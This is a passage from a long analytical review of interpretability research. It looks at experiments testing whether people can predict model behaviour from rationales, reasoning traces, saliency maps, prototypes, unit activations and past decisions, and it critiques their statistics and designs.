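Zheng and colleagues did not include a *positive control*, a case in which an experiment should find an effect if it works properly. Here, that would be a selector with a simple rule that people are known to be able to learn. Without one, the low score has several possible explanations. The selectors may have no rule that people can grasp, or ten examples may be too few to reveal one. The format may also have confused the participants, or they may have made little effort in a short session for which they got no extra pay.

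A control could use the same sentences and format with a different selector, such as one that keeps every word of six letters or more. In the review about Zhao, it would select "Benefits", "strong", "performance" and "remember" from the original. In the altered version, it would not select the replacement word "solid" because it has only five letters. People could therefore work out the right answer, and ten examples might well be enough for them to spot the rule. If participants did well with this selector but still guessed with the real ones, the problem would be the real selectors. If they guessed with both, the test would be too hard to evaluate either kind of selector.

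One control is probably not enough, because a rule about word length is much simpler than anything a neural network is likely to learn. A harder control might keep only adjectives of six letters or more, and an even harder one might also drop adjectives that follow "not". The results would show how complicated a rule people can learn from ten examples, and so which kinds of rule we can exclude based on their score on a real selector.

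### Whether new sentences would be harder

Zheng and colleagues infer that people would do even worse on completely new sentences, given how badly they did after a minimal change, but the study did not test this. The inference seems natural, because someone who can't predict what a selector will choose when "strong" is changed to "solid" is unlikely to predict its exact choice in an unfamiliar sentence.

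In a test with two options, however, new sentences could be easier. Zheng and colleagues' part-of-speech figures show that their selectors choose some kinds of words much more often than others. By my calculation from these figures, the relaxation model selects roughly 61% of adjectives and 44% of nouns, but only about 4% of words outside the main categories, such as articles and prepositions. The policy-gradient model selects about 70% of adjectives. Someone who knew these patterns and saw two sets of words from a new sentence, one selected by the model and one random, would usually identify the model's set.

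Such a score might not show that people learned from the examples, because they already expect adjectives to matter in a film review and might do just as well without seeing any. The habits are also too loose to predict a whole rationale. Predicting that the relaxation model selects every adjective and nothing else would be right for about 77% of words, barely above the 75% for predicting that it drops every word.

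Whether new sentences are harder therefore depends on how similar the wrong options are to the right one. Zheng and colleagues are probably right if the options are as similar as two versions of one rationale. If the options contain different kinds of words, I expect people to score well above 56%, although much of that success could come from general knowledge of film reviews.

### Replications and related work

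Nobody seems to have published a replication of the user study. The abstract of the first author's MIT thesis, *An Analysis of Neural Rationale Models and Influence Functions* (Zheng, 2023), repeats the argument about rationale models and the call for more rigorous evaluation, but mentions no new user study.

*Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022) reports a related survey. People saw a classifier's prediction and the words said to have influenced it most. Some saw the true explanation, while others saw an altered one, which often left out the most important words and highlighted words that had hardly mattered. People mostly agreed with the true explanations, but they also accepted the altered ones more readily than the researchers had expected, perhaps because they looked for ways to justify the prediction.

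Participants in the survey judged single explanations and didn't have to identify the one that came from the model, so the survey is not a replication. But it suggests a risk for rationale matching. If people can find a justification for almost any highlighted words, they will feel they have reasons for their answers even when the reasons are worthless. The participants in the study by Zheng and colleagues who cited grammar and unusual word choices may have been justifying their answers in this way.

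### A study that could settle the question

A better study would need several models and more than one kind of wrong option. It should train each rationale design several times and score each run separately, so that the results don't depend on one network. It should also include selectors built to follow known rules as positive controls, and a selector that picks words at random as a negative control. Nobody should be able to predict the random selector, so a score above chance would reveal a flaw in the questions.

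Each participant would answer three sorts of question:

- *Swapped rationales*, as in the original study, would test whether people know in which direction the selection changes.
- *Change or no change* questions would ask whether a replacement alters the rationale at all. The sentences would come from the natural mix, and the score to beat would be that of always answering "no change".
- *New sentences* would pair the model's true rationale with one from a different model of similar accuracy and rationale length, so that the wrong option also looks sensible.

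The study would also have to show that any success comes from the examples. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design in which people predict a language model's behaviour first without explanations and then with them. The same design would work here, with people answering one set of questions before seeing the examples and an equally difficult set afterwards. Since people may improve through practice, a second group should see examples whose rationales come from the random selector. Only improvement beyond the second group's would count as learning about the model.

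The number of examples should vary too, perhaps from 10 to 30 to 100. Scores that stay at chance with 100 examples would be much stronger evidence against the selector than chance scores with 10. Training a simple program on the same examples and giving it the same questions would also help. Zheng and colleagues mention automated evaluations by Pruthi and colleagues, in which student models take the place of people. If such a program failed even with thousands of examples, the selector's choices would probably follow no rule simple enough for a person to find. If it succeeded where people failed, the selector's choices would follow a pattern that people had missed.

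Participants should also write down the rules they think the selector follows. Zhou and colleagues observe that researchers usually derive claims about a model's behaviour informally, from one or a few explanations, without the standard error tables they use to report its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' measures of coverage, validity and sharpness could fill this gap. For example, if a participant wrote that the selector always keeps adjectives, the researchers could check this against every sentence in the test set and find that the relaxation model keeps 61% of adjectives. They would then know whether a participant with a low score had the wrong rule or a fairly good one that didn't help with the questions.

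Shen and colleagues showed that user studies of rationales can have many more than four participants. They recruited 200 qualified workers online to judge film reviews from the rationales alone. They compared the model's rationales with random selections of the same length, because people judge a review more accurately when they see more of it. They also divided the workers into groups so that nobody could piece together a review from several rationales. Rationale matching would need a similar precaution, since a participant who saw two questions about the same sentence could infer one answer from the other.

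By my calculation, a study comparing people who saw true examples with people who saw random ones needs about 390 independent answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 50%. With 20 answers per person and the correlation of 0.05 assumed above, that means 38 people per group for each model and each kind of question.

Supporting the claim that nobody can predict the selector takes more people, because a score near 50% is convincing only if the confidence interval is narrow enough to exclude any useful level of skill. With 77 people and 20 answers each, under the same assumption, a score of exactly 50% would have an interval from about 46.5% to 53.5%. If the same people did well on the positive controls, this result would show that they had learned almost nothing about the selector from the examples.

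## Other experiments in which people pick the true explanation

The score of 45 out of 80 came from four people, and the wrong options were probably all made the same way. Other researchers have run larger tests in which people also pick, from a set of candidates, the one that really matches the model's behaviour. Average scores range from 21% with four options, which is below chance, to 73% with two. Much of this spread depends on whether people can recognise the right candidate from its content alone, without knowing how the model works.

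### Which sentence influenced which

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. The working is in ordinary English, so readers may take it as a record of how the model reached the answer. A 2025 experiment tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences influenced a later one, as they should be able to if the working is such a record.

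The researchers used the working of two publicly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. To find out whether an earlier sentence influenced a later "target" sentence, they took three steps:

1. They deleted the earlier sentence and left everything else before the target in place.
2. They had the model write the next sentence again at temperature 0, a setting at which it always takes the most probable next word.
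3. They had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the new sentence was in meaning to the original target.

A low rating means the deleted sentence influenced the target. Reasoning models normally generate text partly at random, so at a temperature above 0 the target could change even without the deletion.

One problem concerns a dance class of 20 students, of whom 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the rest take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. DeepSeek-R1 worked out that 16 students were left after contemporary dance and, a few sentences later, wrote the target, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." The participants had to say which of these earlier sentences was crucial for it:

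- (A) "First, total students are 20."
- (B) "0.20 times 20 is 4."
- (C) "That leaves 20 - 4 = 16 students remaining."
- (D) "Let me calculate 25% of 16."

As a hint, participants also saw how the target begins when the crucial sentence is missing, which here was "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25...". The answer is D, because without it the model started to multiply by 0.25, where it had originally divided by 4. Option C is wrong even though it produces the number 16, because the next sentence still mentions "these remaining 16 students" after C is deleted. Most participants answered correctly.

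### What a score of 29% means

Eighty people answered 50 questions each and averaged 29.0% correct, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged 28%, and people without one averaged 30%. Education, experience with AI and familiarity with reasoning texts made no significant difference either. The median time per question was 44 seconds, and slower answers were no more accurate.

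By my calculation, the average is reliably above chance and still very close to it. Its standard error is 8.6/√80 ≈ 0.96 points, so 29.0% lies about four standard errors above 25%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 31%. To see how small the difference is, suppose that a participant knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. The expected score is then

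0.25 + 0.75k

and a score of 0.29 gives k ≈ 0.05. The average participant did about as well as someone who knew the answers to fewer than three of the 50 questions.

That interval is for other people answering the same 50 questions. Some questions were much easier than others, so the interval for a new set of questions would be wider. If the percentage of correct answers varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, which seems plausible to me, it would run from about 23% to 35%, which includes chance.

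A few participants probably had some skill, although nobody did well and the researchers call the failure universal. The scores are more spread out than guessing would produce. Guessing on 50 such questions gives scores with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the chance that at least one of 80 guessers reaches 48% is about 3%.

Pooling the answers did not help much, because participants often agreed on a wrong one. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option, and these shared choices were right 40% of the time, according to the results section. The abstract gives 42% for questions with high agreement. That figure can't come from 25 questions, because 10 right answers make 40% and 11 make 44%, so it may be based on a different cutoff or an earlier count.

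The scores for each model also reflect the shared errors. Participants got 37.8% right on the DeepSeek-R1 questions and 20.9% on the Qwen3-32B questions. A score reliably below chance suggests that they were following some idea about the text that led them to wrong answers.

One Qwen3 question suggests that readers may look for the sentence from which the target follows logically. In a problem about the profit on a house, the target is "Wait, 100% increase is doubling." Most participants chose an earlier sentence saying that a 100% increase would double the value, but the model still wrote essentially the same target without it. Deleting a much earlier sentence, which says the repairs raised the value by 150%, did change the target. When the working is this repetitive, the model can often get the same content from somewhere else.

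I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 20.9%, because the two scores and the overall average imply that only about 26 questions came from Qwen3. The score on a new set of that size could easily be 25% or more.

People are poor judges of how well they read such texts. Participants who expected to do well in this experiment did no better than the others. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) similarly found that 50 people who checked model outputs for errors did not do best with the formats they preferred. Simpler step-by-step text made errors easier to find.

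### Reading is not learning

The participants in the reasoning-text experiment received no training examples, whereas Zheng and colleagues' participants first saw ten true cases, though these helped little. The 29% therefore measures what people can infer from a text with ordinary knowledge of English and arithmetic. It leaves open whether they would improve after studying solved questions about the same model. Their accuracy didn't change significantly between the first question and the last, but they were practicing without seeing the right answers.

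Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step in the working of small Qwen3 models. They had the model finish the problem 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original final answer. Two steps in one solution look almost alike because both raise the possibility that the model has made an error. The first left the probability of the original final answer unchanged, and the second raised it from about 52% to 94%.

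Du and colleagues then trained other language models to find the important steps from the text. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 55% to 60% of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5% were important, close to the limit of about 61% that measurement noise allowed. In solutions with a correct final answer, only 8% to 16% were important, against a limit of 72%. The models may have done better on wrong solutions partly because the important step there is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

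The training set contained about 1,200 solutions by my count, far more than a person would read. If a program learns so little about correct solutions from that many, a few examples would probably not have helped the human participants much, although people might notice things these programs missed.

### Whether deleting one sentence measures influence

Whether a participant is wrong depends on how influence is measured, and measuring it by deleting sentences is debatable. In another question, DeepSeek-R1 works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" By this measure, the crucial sentence is the first one, "Okay, let's see", because without it the model stated the total cost instead. Most participants chose a calculation of the discounted price. I can't see how any reader could have found the right answer, or what finding it would have taught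 them about the model.

Temperature 0 makes such results likely because the method can then detect a tiny influence and miss a large one. If the model's next sentence has a 50.5% probability of starting with "Wait" and a 49.5% probability of starting with "Therefore", a deletion that shifts one percentage point from "Wait" to "Therefore" changes the sentence completely. A deletion that lowers the probability of "Wait" from 95% to 55% has a much larger influence, but the model still writes "Wait", so the method detects no effect.

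*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by sampling. It generates 100 continuations that include a given sentence and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence in its place. From the second group it keeps only those where the new sentence has a different meaning, then compares the two groups' final answers. This measures how much the sentence changes the probabilities of those answers. The model itself writes every version of the text, whereas deletion leaves a gap that the model might never have produced. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits to a model's working had small and unstable effects in decision-making tasks compared with resampling. It also found that resampling has to be repeated, because the content of a removed sentence can reappear later.

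Another difference is that deletion measures only the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. Suppose a model writes "Let me find the price of a pair first", does three calculations, and gives the total. Deleting the plan leaves the calculations in place, so the total stays the same and the plan appears to have had no influence. With resampling, the model may drop both the plan and the calculations.

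Bogdan and colleagues compared their resampling measure with a direct one, in which they stopped the model from attending to a sentence while it processed later ones. The average rank correlation between the two measures was 0.20, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, given the noise and the different kinds of effect. But it is low enough that the "crucial" sentence under one measure could often be a wrong option in a multiple-choice test based on another. Some of the participants' mistakes might therefore have been correct answers under a different measure.

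Du and colleagues add that a step can be logically necessary without changing what we should expect the model to do. If a strong model would solve a logic puzzle from any point in its working, no single step raises its chance of success, though a mistake in one of those steps may still cause it to fail. A reader who picks the logically necessary step has understood the written argument, but the choice may still be scored as an error.

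But using a different measure does not make the text much more revealing about a step's influence. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared the logical links a reader would see between steps with the dependencies that appear when attention to a step is blocked, and the two did not match. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) removed steps one at a time for as long as the model could still reach the correct answer. Fewer steps were left when the ranking of steps was based on the model's activations than when it came from a language model that had only the text. Neither study tested human readers, but together with the result from Du and colleagues, they make me fairly confident that a step's wording is a poor guide to its influence. I am less confident that people would score 29% under a better measure.

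### Matching pictures by their content

People have done better in several experiments with pictures, but they could often succeed there without knowing anything about the model. The same can happen with text. Suppose people are shown the rationale "bad" and "bland" and asked which of two reviews it belongs to. If only one review contains those words, they can match by content, simply by looking for them. To match by knowledge of the model, they would have to choose between two selections that both fit the review, using what they know about which words this selector tends to keep.

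In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) studied a network that had learnt to play Ms. Pac-Man. They explained its moves with saliency maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Here the parts were whole objects, such as a ghost or a cherry. The researchers painted over one object at a time, measured how much this changed the network's estimate of its future score, and shaded the object on the map according to the size of the change.

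Forty participants watched five-second clips of the game and judged whether three frames of a saliency map came from the same clip. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. In the false pairs, Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so his location alone did not reveal the answer. Participants could still work it out from the content of the pictures, using his movement and possibly the positions of the other objects. The improvement may only mean that they got used to reading the maps.

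Pooling participants' answers worked better here than with the reasoning texts. Given a random true pair and a random false pair, there was about an 81% chance that more participants called the true one a match. Individual mistakes seem to have partly cancelled out, whereas readers of the reasoning texts often made the same mistake.

Iyer and colleagues also asked the participants to predict Pac-Man's next move. Those who saw saliency maps of the preceding moments were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those who saw ordinary screenshots. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit of up to about 9 points, but it offers no evidence that the maps improved prediction overall, even though people could link a map to a scene. The maps did help in some situations. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry,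 while 60% of the map group correctly expected him to keep going down, where the map had marked the pellets as important. In another clip, the screenshot group did better.

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, showed people a photo of an animal and four saliency maps, one for each of the classifier's four most likely labels. Participants had to pick the map for the animal's true label. They picked correctly 43.9% of the time with GradCAM, the best of the nine methods, and 22.2% of the time with Integrated Gradients, the worst. Chance was 25%.

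Samuel and colleagues call this a measure of predictability, but here too people can do well by using the content of the maps and choosing the one that best covers the animal. The classifier's top prediction was the true label 96.6% of the time, and a map for that label is more likely to cover the animal than a map for a label it did not predict. GradCAM highlights broad regions, which suits this strategy, while most of the other methods mark scattered pixels. The differences between methods may reflect how easily people can see an animal's outline in the maps more than how well they understand the classifier.

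In the third experiment, the content gives away even more. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) explains an image classifier with *prototypes*, artificially generated pictures of the visual features the classifier responds to. Participants saw a photo with two sets of prototypes, one based on the labels that the photo activated most strongly and one based on random labels. They then chose the set that matched the photo better. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

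For a photo of a tortoise, one set might contain shells and scaly legs and the other might contain parts of a bus. Someone who has never heard of the classifier can match the shells to the tortoise. Scores were lower on photos of birds, where even a random label belongs to another bird, as we should expect if people match by content. The high score does show that the pictures are recognisable, which matters because the method generates them.

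Borycki and colleagues also list 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, two earlier methods. I doubt these figures come from one side-by-side test, because the reported significance levels imply roughly 80 answers for ProDG and more than 500 for EPIC.

### Picking one of four predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tried harder to keep people from relying on what they already knew. They showed participants an image with four possible predictions and an explanation for each, but hid the label names. In the *distinction task*, participants chose the prediction they thought was correct. For two of the explanation methods, participants also chose the prediction they thought the model had made. Most people can't tell similar bird species apart, so they had to use the explanations for the bird photos. Each study had 50 participants, and chance was 25%.

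| Explanations of bird photos | Correct label chosen, model right | Correct label chosen, model wrong | Model's label chosen, model right | Model's label chosen, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

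The GradCAM heatmaps partly revealed the answer. People did well when the model was right and fell to chance when it was wrong, as they would if they chose the most convincing heatmap each time. The last column supports this reading. When the model was wrong, participants still guessed its output correctly more than half the time, so the label the model outputs seems to get a more convincing heatmap whether or not that label is true. People can therefore identify the output when they see the explanations for all four candidates, but this doesn't show that they could predict it from the photo alone.

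BagNet is a useful check on the format because its heatmaps fully determine its prediction. It adds up the values in each label's heatmap and predicts the label with the highest total, so the task is to find the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. A perfect reader would always succeed, but participants succeeded only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Since the rule is simple, they scored low because the heatmaps look too similar, and the same may be true of other tests in which people fail.

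ProtoPNet compares parts of a photo with prototypes from its training images, and participants saw these pairs and rated their similarity. The content of the explanation helps in this task, since a pair that looks alike is a reason to choose its label. But *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE separates the prototypes by label and hides the scores for how strongly each one matched, which the model uses to decide. With those scores, people might have done better, perhaps just by picking the label with the highest ones.

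The ProtoTree task depends most on knowledge of the model. ProtoTree labels a photo by following a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a given prototype is present. Each answer leads to another question or to a label. Participants saw the model's path up to the last two questions and answered those themselves. They had to apply the model's own standard of similarity, so looking at the photo was not enough. They reached the right label 33.8% of the time. If the two questions were equally hard and the answers independent, participants matched the model on about 58% of the questions, compared with 50% by chance.

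Kim and colleagues also tested people on an ordinary decision tree, where participants scored 86.5%, so a failure to understand how trees work does not explain the earlier result. Participants had trouble because they judged similarity differently from the network. Their own similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's scores.

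## Predicting a classifier's decisions from past decisions alone

A simpler way to learn how a classifier behaves is to watch it label a series of inputs, without any explanation, and try to predict the next label. This is called forward simulation, and it resembles what people do when they use a spam filter for a few weeks. In experiments with photos, people learned little about a whole classifier this way. They did much better at predicting the output of one small part of a vision network, as long as the test photos were extreme cases.

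### Sixty photos and a baseball classifier

In *Mental models of AI-based systems*, Bos, Glasgow and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict how an image classifier would perform. The participants' predictions did not improve over the trials. Some of the same researchers then ran a second experiment, which *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) describes in more detail.

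The classifier decides whether a photo is about baseball. Most of the non-baseball photos show other sports, such as soccer or basketball. A neural network turns each photo into 4,096 numbers, called features. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, then uses those numbers to choose the label.

The 149 participants, recruited online, went through three blocks of 20 photos. For each photo, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's label and rated their confidence, and then learned what the classifier had decided. The classifier is normally over 90% accurate, but the researchers picked photos so that it was right on 14 of the 20 in each block. In each block, it wrongly rejected three baseball photos and accepted three that weren't about baseball.

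The control group saw each photo by itself throughout. From the second block on, the other group also saw the photo's four nearest neighbours, meaning the photos with the most similar features.

| Average number of correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Group with neighbours from block 2 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting that the classifier is right | 14 | 14 | 14 |

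The control group scored above the 10 expected from coin flips but never reached the trivial baseline of 14. Its score rose from 12.0 to 13.4, then fell to 12.8. Harder photos can't explain the drop, because half the participants saw the second and third blocks in reverse order. The rise is harder to interpret because everyone started with the same block, and its photos may have been more difficult.

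### How people end up below the baseline

The participants could easily have scored close to 14 by predicting that the classifier would agree with them, since the control group labelled about 98% of the photos correctly. They lost points by predicting errors on the wrong photos.

Suppose a participant knows the correct label of every photo, predicts that the classifier will get n of them wrong, and is right about h of those. The score is then

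14 − n + 2h

so predicting errors pays off only if more than half of the predicted errors are real. Since the classifier gets 30% of the photos wrong, each error predicted at random costs 0.4 points on average. Someone who has noticed that there are about six errors per block, and tries to find six without knowing where they are, will average 11.6. The feedback may therefore have hurt some participants, by showing them how often the classifier fails but not when.

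Participants who scored below the baseline may still have learned something. The control group averaged 12.8, which is what people would score by guessing three errors at random. But people would also average 12.8 if they predicted six errors and got 2.4 of them right on average, a hit rate of 40% compared with the 30% expected from guessing. We can't tell from the averages which of these happened.

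The comments suggest that people did notice something about the difficult photos. Before learning the classifier's decision, they commented on 70% of the photos it wrongly accepted as baseball, compared with 53% to 61% of the others. Some of the more successful participants also changed their ideas about the classifier. One had expected it to look for bats and gloves, but came to think that the field and the uniforms mattered more. Less successful participants struggled to find any pattern, and one wrote that "the only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion."

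### Why the neighbours helped and misled

To find the neighbours, Glasgow and colleagues used t-SNE, which reduces each photo's 4,096 features to a position on a flat map and is designed to keep similar photos close together. They then took the four closest photos on the map.

Neighbours are informative because a random forest tends to give the same label to photos with similar features. Suppose a photo of a cricket match is surrounded by baseball photos on the map. A participant can see that it isn't baseball, but can infer from its position that its features resemble those of baseball photos, and so predict that the classifier will get it wrong. The participant doesn't need to know what the features represent.

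The results for individual photos fit this account. Participants who saw the neighbours predicted the classifier's decision better than the control group when most of the neighbours belonged to the class it chose, and worse when few did. They apparently followed the neighbours in both cases. One likely reason the neighbours were sometimes misleading is that a flat map loses much of the information in 4,096 numbers, so two photos can be close on the map even though the random forest separates them.

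The benefit was also smaller than it looks. The difference between the groups grew from 0.5 points in the second block to 1.5 in the third, but 0.6 points of that growth came from the control group's decline. Assuming the groups were equally large and equally varied, I estimate from the reported test statistic that the average of 14.3 has a standard error of about 0.19. That puts it only about 1.6 standard errors above the trivial baseline of 14, so the experiment doesn't reliably show that people with neighbours can beat that baseline.

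It also doesn't show that they learned from past decisions. The neighbours gave them new information about the photo they were judging, and anyone could have followed the neighbours' majority from the start, without feedback. In this respect, neighbours are more like an explanation of the test input than examples.

Unexpectedly, people labelled the photos less accurately when they saw the neighbours. Before seeing any, this group labelled 98.9% of the photos correctly. With neighbours, their accuracy fell to 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, or about one more mistake for every 20 photos. On one photo, only 56% of them gave the correct label, compared with 99% of the control group. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the photos as the classifier does. Alternatively, the neighbours may have changed how people understood the question, which was whether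 the photo was about baseball "in some way". Either way, the drop in accuracy is a problem if the person's job is to catch the classifier's mistakes.

### Photos that excite one unit

People have been much more successful at predicting the output of a *unit*, a small part of a vision network that outputs a high number when a photo contains a certain pattern. Some units respond to stripes, and others to parts of a dog's face. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw nine photos that gave a unit some of its highest outputs and nine that gave it some of its lowest. They then saw two new photos, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one with the high output. After each answer, they learned whether they were right.

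With real photos as examples, the ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 92% of the time. With no examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance, so they must have got most of their knowledge from the examples. Artificial images, generated by a program to produce the highest possible output, raised accuracy to only 82%. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed that real photos helped more, and found no significant difference between experts and people without experience of such networks.

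*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test with nine networks and more than 1,900 people recruited online. Accuracy with real photos was about 80% for all the networks. Newer and larger networks were no easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

These scores are for single units, but a classifier's label depends on many units. Someone who can predict when one unit responds to stripes may still be unable to predict whether the network will label a photo a zebra.

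People can also choose correctly without knowing what excites a unit, by working out what doesn't. If all nine low-output photos show corn and one of the new photos does too, the other new photo must be the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by replacing only the nine high-output photos with photos from the middle of the output range, which reveal little or nothing about what excites the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for the network ViT-B/32.

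Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 gains about 26 points and ResNet-50 about 23, although ResNet-50 had the higher original score (83% against 80%). I wouldn't conclude that ViT-B/32's units are easier to understand, because both networks score about 57% if we divide each gain by the largest gain possible from its baseline, as Mayne and colleagues do for explanations. Most of the success remains after the correction, so elimination can't account for it.

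### What happens with less extreme photos

The high scores come from tests that the researchers deliberately made as easy as possible. In the 2023 study, each unit's high-output examples came from the 180 photos with the highest outputs, and its high-output test photos came from the next 20. The network's photo collection contains about 1.28 million images, so the test photos and the examples produced extremely similar outputs.

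Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task harder for two of the networks. They kept the same examples but took the high-output test photos from the 99th percentile of the unit's outputs and chose less extreme low-output photos as well. A photo at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99% of photos do, but by my calculation about 12,800 photos rank above it. With real photos as examples, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further when the test photos came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. With artificial images as examples, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile, so the researchers did not test those examples with the harder photos.

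The harder photos could excite a unit for a reason the examples didn't show. For instance, a unit might respond very strongly to dogs and more weakly to cars. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of outputs, where separate kinds of response might appear as separate peaks. They found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because responses to dogs and cars could overlap and form one peak.

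The units people predicted best in the easy test weren't necessarily the ones they predicted best in the harder tests. A high score on extreme photos is therefore a poor guide to how well people understand a unit's behaviour on typical photos.

Altering a photo also makes prediction much harder. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photos that strongly excited a unit and made two copies of each, covering a different part of each copy with a plain square. Participants chose which copy excited the unit more. If a unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, covering the head should reduce its output much more than covering the grass.

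Again, the researchers made the difference as large as they could, placing one square where it reduced the output most and the other where it left the output highest. Without examples, people chose correctly 60% of the time, presumably because they could guess that the main object in the photo mattered. With examples, they chose correctly between 66% and 68% of the time, whether they saw real photos, artificial images or a mixture. The examples closed only about a sixth of the gap between 60% and perfect prediction. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, real photos closed more than four fifths of the corresponding gap.

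So a person can recognise the sort of photo that activates a unit without knowing which part of the photo activates it. If all the examples show dogs on grass, a person can pick out another photo of a dog on grass, but can't tell from the examples whether the unit responds to the dog, its head or the grass. The experiment with covered photos tests which part of the input matters, as does replacing one word in a sentence to see whether a rationale changes.

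Colin and colleagues later had people study nine photos that strongly excited a feature of a network, with heatmaps showing where it responded, and then click where they expected it to respond in a new photo. This meant there was no wrong option to eliminate. A feature here is a pattern that a separate program extracts from many units, because single units often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers chose the new photos at random from many categories and tested features that mattered for the network's prediction on each photo, so they didn't need extreme examples.

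The median score for each of the six networks was between 71 and 86, on a scale where 50 means a click on a spot with average response and 100 means a click on the spot with the strongest response. This is encouraging, but people knew the feature was present and only had to find it. They could probably have scored above 50 without examples by clicking on the main object. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since they were most confident about the network on which their clicks were least accurate.

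### What makes a model's behaviour learnable

The baseball experiment differs from the experiments with units in several ways, so we can't determine by comparing them why people failed in the first and succeeded in the others. Comparisons within each experiment are more useful.

Zimmermann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about the effect of distance between the examples and the test. When they changed the test photos but kept the same kinds of examples and units, participants' accuracy dropped. The baseball photos were also relatively hard. The classifier was wrong on 30% of them, compared with less than 10% normally, and many had neighbours from the other class. Participants who had learned how the classifier treats typical baseball photos would have had little chance to use that knowledge.

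The choice of examples also matters. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw a single high-output photo were right 73% of the time, while those who saw nine high-output and nine low-output photos were right 91% of the time. A single photo contains many things that might excite a unit. With nine, the cause is probably something they share, and the low-output photos rule out some of what remains. The baseball participants received 40 decisions before the last block, more than twice as many examples, but these came in no helpful order and one at a time, so people had to compare them from memory.

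A developer could make a classifier look more predictable than it is by showing users only clear-cut examples and then testing them on clear-cut inputs. Users will do well on such a test, and may come to trust their predictions on borderline inputs too. If they see only borderline examples, they may never find out what the classifier does with ordinary inputs. A fair test should take its inputs from the range that users will meet, and report the scores for easy and hard inputs separately.

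The evidence that simpler rules are easier to predict is weaker. Borowski and colleagues noticed that people did well on units whose example photos shared a clear shape or part of an object, and badly on units whose examples were varied or matched no familiar concept. But they observed this after seeing the results, and were often surprised that people had found the right answer.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn to recognize when an AI system makes mistakes. The experiments varied how simple the conditions for a mistake were, whether the system always failed under those conditions or only sometimes, and how many features described each case. All three affected how well people understood the system and worked with it. The baseball classifier is difficult in all three respects. Its errors depend on 4,096 features that people can't see, and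 two photos that look equally unusual to people can get different labels.

The same applies to rationales. A person who sees ten reviews in which the selector keeps "terrible" or "wonderful" can probably predict that it will keep "awful". The selections that changed in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues are more like the photos in the middle of a unit's range, because they probably involve words close to the selector's cutoff. To predict such a change, a person would need to know where the cutoff is, which is very hard to infer from examples of words far above or below it.

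## Adding explanations to the examples

In the baseball experiment, people who had watched the classifier make 40 decisions predicted the next ones no better than someone who always assumed it was right. They might have done better if each decision had come with an explanation showing which words or pixels mattered. To test this, researchers show one group examples with explanations and another group the same examples without them. Both groups then predict the model's output on new inputs, and the difference between their scores is the gain from the explanations. For text classifiers, the gain in predicting labels has been too small to distinguish from zero. Some explanations of image classifiers have raised accuracy by 20 points or more, mainly when the classifier relied on a simple cue such as snow in the background.

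### Hiding the explanations during the test

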